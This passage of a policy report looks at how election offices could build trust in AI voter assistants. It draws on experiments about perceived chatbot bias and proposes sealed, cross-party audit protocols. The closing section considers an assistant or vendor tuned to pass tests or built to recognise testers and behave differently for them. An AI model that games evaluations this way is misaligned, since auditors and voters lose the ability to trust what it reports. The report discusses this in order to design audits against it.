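- If the passages don't contain enough to answer the question, a person reviews it.
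- The model receives the question and the passages, but no information about who is asking.

Human review is safer than relying on the model's guess, but it needs staff on duty. If a voter writes at nine on the night before an election, staff may not read the question before the voter needs an answer.

The researchers also planned three checks before launch. For accuracy, one model writes questions that voters might ask, VIOLETS and plain GPT-4o-mini answer them, and a judge model with web access scores the answers from 0 to 100. The team then reviews the low-scoring answers. For safety, another model writes difficult requests, including demands for a voting recommendation and questions involving personal data. Finally, software compares VIOLETS's answers to real residents' questions with the official answers and measures how similar they are.

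An office could copy most of this evaluation, with some changes. Two sentences can have very similar meanings and still give different closing times, so a similarity score can't replace an answer key. Beating plain GPT-4o-mini is also an easy test, because that model dates from 2024 and doesn't have the county's documents. None of the three checks compares how VIOLETS treats supporters of different parties. The adversarial test questions include "Are mail-in ballots fraudulent?", although this is an ordinary question for a worried voter to ask. The safety score needs to reward a factual answer more than a refusal.

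The trial's design is strong. During the November 2026 midterms, the researchers planned to randomly assign county residents to the chatbot, to search, or to filler questions unrelated to elections. Comparing search with filler shows the effect of official information alone, and comparing the chatbot with search shows what conversation adds. They planned to measure knowledge, conspiracy beliefs, political engagement and trust in local election officials. The university's page was written before the trial and reports no results. It also gives no scores from the checks before launch.

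Montgomery County votes heavily Democratic. Unless the researchers recruited extra Republicans, the trial may have included too few to show whether voters in the two parties responded differently.

### When someone calls the assistant biased

In all these experiments, participants used the chatbot without hearing from anyone who wanted them to distrust it, but an election office can't assume the same of voters. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of accusing a chatbot of political bias. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change the person's mind over three rounds.

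Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens. One was blank. Another contained a general caution that AI systems can be biased. The third contained a claim that ChatGPT's training data was biased against the reader's own party. The fourth added true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and genuine photographs of him. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump.

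People who saw the blank screen moved 1.20 points away from the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the third screen moved 0.93 points, and those who saw the fourth moved 0.86, which is 28% less than with the blank screen (plausibly between 16% and 40% less). Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% gave it up completely after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the strongest accusation.

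The general caution did less harm than either partisan accusation, so the damage came mainly from the claim that ChatGPT was against the reader's party. The researchers found no significant difference in how Democrats and Republicans responded, but they warn that the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Even without an accusation, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

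ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so an election office's assistant could pass every test of its answers and one social media post could still weaken their effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison also made the same company look Democratic to Republicans and Republican to Democrats, using only facts. Doing this to an elected secretary of state would be even easier, because the secretary belongs to a party and has probably been photographed with its leaders.

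Even the strongest accusation left almost three-quarters of the persuasion intact. People who had read it also wrote and argued more, which gives an assistant a chance to respond with evidence. The office should therefore add follow-ups such as "Your boss is a Democrat, so why should I believe you?" to its test set.

Real voters may be more likely to avoid the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison paid participants who had agreed to take part, whereas a suspicious voter can close the window or never open it. In the experiment, the accusation made people less willing to let AI challenge their views again. On the other hand, the researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible about disputed economic questions. A voter who wants the address of a polling place has less reason to care about the source's politics.

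### Chatbots that lean the other way

A chatbot with an obvious political leaning can still change people's minds about facts. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. The left-leaning one searched outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to express its side's principles, though both were supposed to cite independent fact-checkers where possible.

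In two experiments, a total of 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated that headline again. Everyone used two chatbots in the first experiment and chose one of them in the second.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, used both chatbots | Change in trust, chose one |
|---|---|---|
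| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A chatbot's politics made little difference to these changes. In the first experiment, people gained less trust in a true headline if it favoured the other side and the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them. The researchers found no such effect for false headlines. Everyone used a chatbot between their two ratings of a headline, so part of the change may come from being asked twice. But being asked twice can't easily explain why trust moved in the direction of the chatbot's verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

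This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but they told people directly that ChatGPT was biased against their party, while He and colleagues showed people each chatbot's typical sources and let them work out its politics. An explicit accusation may damage trust more than a visible difference in politics. In both experiments, people also learned a good deal from a source they had reason to think was on the other side.

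When a headline was true, wrong verdicts influenced people about as much as correct ones. If an assistant tells a voter that a genuine notice about a moved polling place is false, the voter may well believe the assistant. An office that raises trust in its assistant also increases the harm each error can do.

When people in the second experiment could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A voter who distrusts the county's assistant can similarly go to a commercial chatbot that seems friendlier, and then won't see the county's answers, however fair they are.

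### Whether an AI label makes text seem less partisan

Some officials may hope that voters will see a machine as more neutral than a politician's staff. Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the tendency to regard machines as objective and accurate. He et al. cite a 2023 study by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman as evidence that simply labeling AI as the source can make people perceive less partisan bias.

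An office shouldn't rely on this advantage in 2026. Since that study, Trump has signed an order against "woke AI", and Americans of both parties have rated most leading chatbots as leaning left. Some of the advantage may remain, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most people in their control group did not yet have strong opinions about the political bias of language models. But they expect politicians' attacks on AI to continue, and their experiment shows that a few sentences can quickly change people's view of a chatbot.

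An election office could easily run a direct test of whether labelling an answer as AI-written changes how partisan voters think it is. The second experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* gave some people a misleading article with a human byline and others one with an AI byline. The office could do the same with an accurate answer about drop boxes, labelling it as the work of an AI assistant, the county's staff or the elected clerk by name, and then ask people from each party whether it favours one side. Whatever the result, the office should tell voters that they are using AI, because finding out that it had hidden this would confirm their suspicions.

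### Questions the experiments leave open

None of these studies tested an assistant that carries the name of an elected official from the opposing party, as Arizona's BallotBot does for the state's Republicans. They also provide little evidence on whether distrustful voters would open an official assistant at all, and none tested repeated use over a whole election season.

UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* reports that a study now under way will compare CivicChats, a chatbot about ballot measures, with other sources of information. It will measure voters' understanding, their confidence in their decisions and how well they justify their positions. The results will help an election office decide whether its assistant should cover ballot measures, but they won't show much about whether voters of different parties trust an assistant.

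The most important gap in these studies is that none tested whether publishing the results of neutrality tests, the main remedy for distrust, changes the minds of distrustful voters. It might, because people respond to concrete facts about safeguards and could check a published list of questions and replies. It might also do nothing, because few people will read the list or because they assume that the office chose easy questions. It could even backfire if a voter who had never thought about bias reads that the assistant was right only for Democrats in 30 pairs and only for Republicans in 24, and remembers that Democrats did better.

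A researcher could test whether publishing the assistant's neutrality results increases trust by recruiting voters from one party and telling all of them, truthfully, that the assistant belongs to an official from the other party. A random half would then see the published results. Everyone would ask the assistant a question about election integrity, say whether it treats both parties fairly, and take a short quiz on the facts. The experiment would then be repeated with voters from the other party. If publication undid half the damage that the strongest accusation caused in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, detecting that effect with 80% probability would take about 2,520 voters from each party, 1,260 in each half.

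No one has run such an experiment, so an office has no good evidence yet that publishing its tests will win over the voters who distrust it most. It should still publish them so that critics can find errors and check its claims.

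## Letting distrustful parties check the service

A sceptic has little reason to believe an election office's test of its own assistant. The office chose the questions, graded the answers and decided what to publish, and it could have kept testing until it got a flattering result. Even an honest office has this problem, because outsiders can't tell its report from a dishonest one. It has to give control of the evidence to people it can't direct, including some who would be glad to find fault with it.

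Research on election audits, which covers ballots rather than AI assistants, suggests that who does the checking matters a great deal. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, reports survey experiments with 2,000 Americans in which how officials conducted an audit affected voters' confidence much more than its results did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. A poster on the study, with the same title, adds that Republicans and Democrats viewed a few features of audits quite differently. In Bright Line Watch's 2021 survey, *Still miles apart*, information about the official audit in Maricopa County more than doubled Republicans' confidence in the vote count.

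### How parties test voting machines

Election offices already let rival parties test their equipment. Before each election, staff run ballots with known votes through the scanners and compare the machine's count with the known totals. Boulder County Elections' *2026 Primary Election Logic and Accuracy Test (LAT)* (2026) describes one Colorado county's testing board, which has one voter from each major party. Each member gets 25 blank test ballots, and the members mark them, add up the expected totals and choose which scanner to use. The machine's count must match theirs exactly. Staff correct any software error and start the test again. The board and the county clerk then sign a statement that lists any problems and each device's seal number.

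An assistant's testers can copy most of this process. The parties bring their own test material and decide the right answers before the machine produces any, and the signed record includes the faults.

Arizona also keeps the test votes secret from the county in advance, and the secretary of state's staff mark the ballots. Votebeat's *Public tests of election equipment aim to thwart conspiracy theories* describes one of these tests in Yuma County in 2022. The testers found a screen that showed party names in black instead of the colours the state requires, so the county reprogrammed it and the team flew back the same day to test it again.

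Apart from staff and the party observers required by law, only a reporter and a lawyer for the Democratic Party watched this. The Republican observer, county chairman Russell Jones, left confident in the tabulators and ready to tell party members so, but he was still worried about drop boxes. In Mohave County, about 20 people came, some of whom said their parties had told them to. They began with sceptical questions and gave a standing ovation at the end. An office that wants sceptics to watch therefore needs the parties to send them, and should expect to reassure them only about what they watched.

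Voting machine tests also have a simpler pass mark. Minnesota repeats its tests until every machine is perfect, according to News From The States' *Minnesota begins routine election machine tests*. No assistant that writes free text can be guaranteed perfect, so its testers need a limit on how much slant is acceptable. Even voting machine tests can miss errors. *Northampton County begins testing voting machines* reports that insufficient testing in that Pennsylvania county missed one that later caused confusion in an election.

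### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon has let ordinary voters write part of the state's official voter pamphlet. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 18 to 24 voters studies one ballot measure for three to five days. The organisers draw the panel at random and balance it by residence, party, voting history and age. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time. The panel then writes its key findings and the arguments on each side for the pamphlet.

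Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* puts an 11-member commission in charge of choosing the measures and convening the panels. The governor appoints three members, mostly on the advice of party leaders in the state senate, and former moderators and panellists choose the other eight. The commission can't accept money from political committees, company treasuries or unions, and it must publish the name of anyone who gives more than $100 in a year. Campaigners may comment on a panel's draft but can't change it. Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011) provides that the secretary of state "shall have printed" whatever statement a panel submits, so the secretary can't withhold an inconvenient one.

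Many voters used the statements. *Improving Direct Democracy through the Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, 2018) reports that the share of voters aware of the review rose from 43% in 2010 to 54% in 2014, and that 60% to 75% rated the statements at least somewhat useful. But only 35% trusted them a lot or completely, while 54% trusted them a little. Voters trusted the state's own summaries about as much, so independent authorship seems to have added little trust. These figures are rough because one of the telephone surveys had a response rate of 3%.

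The statements did teach people something. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. People who read only the panel's statement answered about 50% of factual questions correctly, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. Readers became less accurate on three of the 69 claims with enough data, though this could be due to chance given how many claims were tested. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) found slightly smaller gains among ethnic minorities. John Gastil took part in nearly all the research on the review, so a study by an unconnected team would be welcome.

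Publicising the role of the two sides may not increase trust. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) measured trust in randomly chosen panels on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49, and Republicans were less trusting than Democrats. Telling Californians that advocates for and against the measure had taken part lowered trust by 0.04. The drop was 0.07 among Republicans, though the difference between the parties was not significant. Cao and Athey, however, found that trust rose when they told voters that both parties oversee elections. This may be because voters expect advocates to try to win and overseers to try to prevent cheating. An office should test how its description of the checks affects trust before printing it on every page.

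Voters can learn from a panel they don't fully trust. Már and Gastil found that a statement's effect on knowledge and voting intentions hardly depended on trust in such panels, though in the larger pooled study, the gains were somewhat bigger among people with more faith in public discussion.

A state that can't censor its critics can still silence them by withholding money, and lack of money ended Oregon's reviews. Each panel cost about $75,000, the law provided no funding, and the state has convened no official panel since 2016, according to Gastil's *Can Voters Trust Each Other?*. The law forbids the commission to hold a review if it has too little money four months before an election. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission. The pamphlet manual that the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) issued in August still has a section on the commission, but the November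 ballot contained no citizens' initiative for a panel to review, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?* (2026).

### Who appoints, who pays and who can block publication

| Who checks | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office itself | The office | The office | The office |
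| A university team | The office, or both parties jointly | The office or a foundation | The funder, unless the contract rules it out |
| A board with equal party nominees | Each party names half | The state | Either party, by deadlock |
| An independent agency | The governor, legislature or voters | The state | The head of the agency, or the legislature through its budget |
| Anyone, through open access | Nobody | Each tester | Nobody |

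A university has the skills to run the test, but many Republicans distrust universities, and a team that hopes for another contract has a reason to judge the assistant leniently. The contract should therefore require the office to pay the full fee in advance and give it no right to edit or delay the results.

A party board is the easiest for partisans to trust, because each party has a member on it, but it is also the easiest to deadlock. In November 2020, the board that certifies results in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, split evenly on whether to certify the count. The board has two members from each party, and it took hours to reverse itself and certify.

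Independent agencies, like the university website that answers Icelanders' questions about the EU, work best where people already accept them as neutral, but many state auditors in the United States are elected as party candidates. Trust also depends on the level of government. KSL's *Trust in election oversight splits along party lines* reports that nearly half of Utah's Republicans trusted local government most, and fewer than a quarter trusted the federal government most. Federal approval might therefore do little to increase trust in a Utah county's assistant.

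Open access lets anyone question a copy of the assistant with the same model, instructions and documents. The office can't choose the testers, and sceptics can test the copy themselves instead of trusting other testers. But testers can choose to publish only the answers that suit them, and few people have time to test properly.

These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to combine the approaches. The parties can write the questions, a university can run the test, and open access can let everyone else check the result. Scientists who disagree have worked in a similar way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising for most people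 and levelled off only among the least happy. Political parties are harder to bring together because a party may gain votes by rejecting an agreed test, whereas a scientist who does so loses standing with colleagues.

The office also needs a permanent place to publish. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and Britain tells central government departments to publish similar records. A typical entry describes what a system does, what data it uses and whom to contact. The documents that US federal agencies must request from vendors would provide much of the information for an election assistant's entry. A register can include an audit's results, but it can't replace the audit because the operator writes the entry.

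### A proposed test for November 2028

The proposed protocol below is for a state that votes on November 7, 2028. It relies on sealed questions, which neither the office nor the vendor sees before the test. Each party seals its questions by publishing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of them.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. With the common method SHA-256, the code is always 64 characters long, whatever the file's size. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" with 185f8db3, so even changing one letter to a capital is obvious. Anyone with the file can calculate its code, but nobody can practically work out the file from its code or make a second file with the same code. If a party publishes its code in June, it can't swap in harder questions in August without everyone noticing. Each party should add a line of random characters to its file,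 because otherwise someone could guess the contents and check the guess against the code.

1. **February 1.** The office, the vendor, both state parties and a university team sign an agreement. The office pays the whole fee to an independent account. Nobody who signs may edit or delay the results.
2. **March 1.** A cross-party panel publishes the limit for slant, here 2 percentage points, with the formula and the grading rules.
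3. **May 15.** Each party gives the university team two files of 145 procedural questions, and 20 spare questions for emergencies. Every question comes in three wordings and two languages, with the correct answer and its legal source. The team checks the answers against the law.
4. **June 1.** The parties publish the fingerprints of their final files.
5. **August 14.** The office records the exact version of its assistant and stops changing it. A coin toss decides which of each party's two main files the team uses. The team enters the questions through the public website, so that the office can't easily tell them from ordinary traffic.
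6. **August 15.** The parties release the files that the team used, and anyone can check the fingerprints. Each party has a week to challenge an answer in the key, but only by citing the law. The team publishes its rulings.
7. **August 28.** The team publishes every question, answer and grade, including all failures.
8. **September 11.** If the office has had to make corrections, the team tests the new version with the files that are still sealed. It publishes the results by September 22.

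The August test asks each question in five ways: as a voter with no stated affiliation, as a volunteer for each of the two parties, and as a volunteer for each of two charities, which serve as controls. This takes 290 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 8,700 conversations and gives 1,740 party pairs, which should be about enough for a limit of 2 points. The coin toss discourages a party from putting all its trick questions in one file. Each party could also add ten integrity questions for the cross-party panel to grade separately.

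The party of the official who runs the assistant has a motive to leak its own questions to the office, and a fingerprint can't prevent that. The team should therefore report accuracy separately for each party's questions. If the assistant gets 99% right on the official's party's half and 93% on the other, either someone leaked questions or one half was easier, and readers can use the published files to judge which. A sceptic can also ignore the half from the official's party, but the remaining questions are too few to judge slant reliably. Even a fair assistant would stay within the 2-point limit on one half only about a third of the time.

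### Keeping the tested version in service

The August results apply only to the version the team tested, so the office should record which model, system prompt, filters and document collection the assistant used for every reply. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Jimenez, Buntin and Velez-Perez, 2023) reports that Texas officials have to demonstrate on a sample of voting equipment that nobody has altered its source code. Similarly, an election office can publish the fingerprints of its prompt and documents and let outsiders compare them with the files.

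The office usually can't do this for the language model, because the vendor keeps the file. It has to rely on a contract that requires the vendor to report changes, and on daily test questions that may reveal a change the vendor didn't report. Running an openly available model on its own servers would let the office do this, but it would then have to maintain and secure the system itself.

On September 23, 45 days before the vote, states must have sent ballots to the military and overseas voters who have requested them. That is a sensible date to freeze the assistant. A complete freeze would be dangerous, because a court may extend a deadline or a flood may close a polling place, so the rules should depend on what changes:

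| Change | Before the freeze | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Date, address or opening hours | Two people check it against the official record | The same, plus a public notice within an hour |
| System prompt, filters or documents | Rerun all the published questions | Only to repair a serious error, followed by the parties' spare questions |
| Language model | Rerun the published questions and a new sealed set | None. If the model fails, replace the assistant with a fixed menu |

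The 40 spare questions can reveal a bad repair, but they are far too few to support a new claim about slant. After an emergency change, the office should tell voters that the August result no longer covers the whole service.

### Corrections, complaints and logs

When the assistant gives a wrong answer, the office should announce it where voters will see it, at the top of the chat window and on the election page. A useful notice is specific:

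> From 9 a.m. on October 12 to 2 p.m. on October 13, this assistant wrongly said that ballot drop boxes close at 8 p.m. They close at 7 p.m. The error appeared in 214 conversations. We have corrected it and checked the other closing times.

The office should send the notice to both parties at the same time, so that neither can accuse it of warning the other first. It should keep old notices on a public page, because deleting them after a week would make it look as if it were hiding a pattern.

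Complaints also need to be judged without favouritism. A staff member who will not judge the complaint can remove the person's name and party and restate the alleged fault in plain words, such as "the reply left out how to correct a signature". A voter's own wording often reveals their politics. Two reviewers from different parties then compare the reply with the law. If the error could stop someone voting, they should decide within a day, or within hours in the final week before the election. The office can ask complainants for their party on a separate form and later publish how many complaints from each party it upheld. A gap between parties would give outsiders a reason to read the cases, though it would not prove bias, since one party may send weaker complaints.

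Real conversations are the best evidence of how the service treats voters, and the hardest to release safely. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Removing the names, addresses and licence numbers that voters will type into an assistant isn't enough, because someone who writes that they are the only wheelchair user at a small polling place can be identified without them.

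The office could publish daily counts by topic and language, along with a random sample of conversations. Outsiders should draw the sample, and two people should read each conversation before release and drop any that might identify someone. The auditors can examine the complete logs in a secure room under a duty of confidentiality. A lawyer should check the plan before launch, because public records law may require the office to keep or release more than it intends. The office should explain this to voters in the chat window before they type.

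### How the arrangement can fail

A party may refuse to take part, but election law usually lets a test go ahead without it. Under Boulder County Elections' rules, no process waits for an absent board member, and Texas only requires officials to make "every reasonable effort" to include each party that holds a primary, according to FindLaw. The office should also go ahead if a party refuses. It can publish its invitation, keep the place open until the last day, and ask voters or lawyers who support the absent party to write that party's half of the questions. This keeps the test balanced, but it will persuade few of the party's supporters if their leaders call the substitutes traitors. The office has no good reply if a party decides it gains more from accusing the service of bias than from getting an answer.

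Nominees can also deadlock. Oregon uses small committees to write neutral explanations of ballot measures. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Explanatory Statement Committees* explains that two supporters and two opponents choose a neutral fifth member, and the secretary of state chooses if they can't agree. If the committee adopts nothing, the pamphlet prints a draft from a legislative committee. A fallback is worth copying, but a secretary of state can't be the tiebreaker in a test of the secretary's own assistant. To choose a tiebreaker, the parties could take turns striking names from a list of retired judges until one is left. Publication should never need a vote. If the nominees disagree about a grade, the team can publish both grades with the reasons. This makes the evidence public, but sometimes the nominees still won't agree on whether an answer about fraud was fair.

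Publishing every failure gives opponents material for attacks. If 1% of the 8,700 answers are wrong, a campaign could post one of the 87 errors every day from August 28 until the election and still have some left. The office should give each answer a web page showing the matching answer to the other party's voter, the overall count and the date of the correction, so that journalists can check a claim in a minute. If the quoted answer was wrong, the office should admit it before explaining the context. To guard against forged screenshots, each reply could carry a short code that anyone can look up to confirm its wording. Even so, many more people will see the screenshot than the web page. Publishing less would be worse, because a single leaked failure would then look like one of many hidden ones.

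Finally, staff may tune the assistant to the test. The office should correct faults that the test exposes, so the published questions soon become easy, and new sealed questions are needed to show whether the service has improved. If the assistant gets 99% right on last year's questions and 94% on equally hard new ones, staff have probably fixed individual answers without fixing the causes. A vendor could also cheat by recognising the testers. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by spreading their questions over time and using ordinary internet connections, and the auditors can compare test answers with similar conversations in the logs. These checks wouldn't reliably expose a careful cheat inside a model that only the vendor can inspect, but such a cheat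 couldn't alter answers that the software copies from a checked record, such as the election date.
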